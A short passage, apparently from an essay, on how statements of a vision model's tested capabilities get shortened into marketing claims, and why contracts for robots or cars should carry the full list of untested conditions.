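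Even with a statement like this, someone has to judge which alternatives to test, and they can't list any they haven't thought of. People will also shorten the statement, probably to a claim in a press release or on a product page that the model "understands objects", and a buyer may never see the sentence about soft bags. That hardly matters for a photo app. For a robot or a car, the contract or safety case should include the full statement, and the buyer should check the list of untested conditions against a few weeks of pictures from the place where the model will work.
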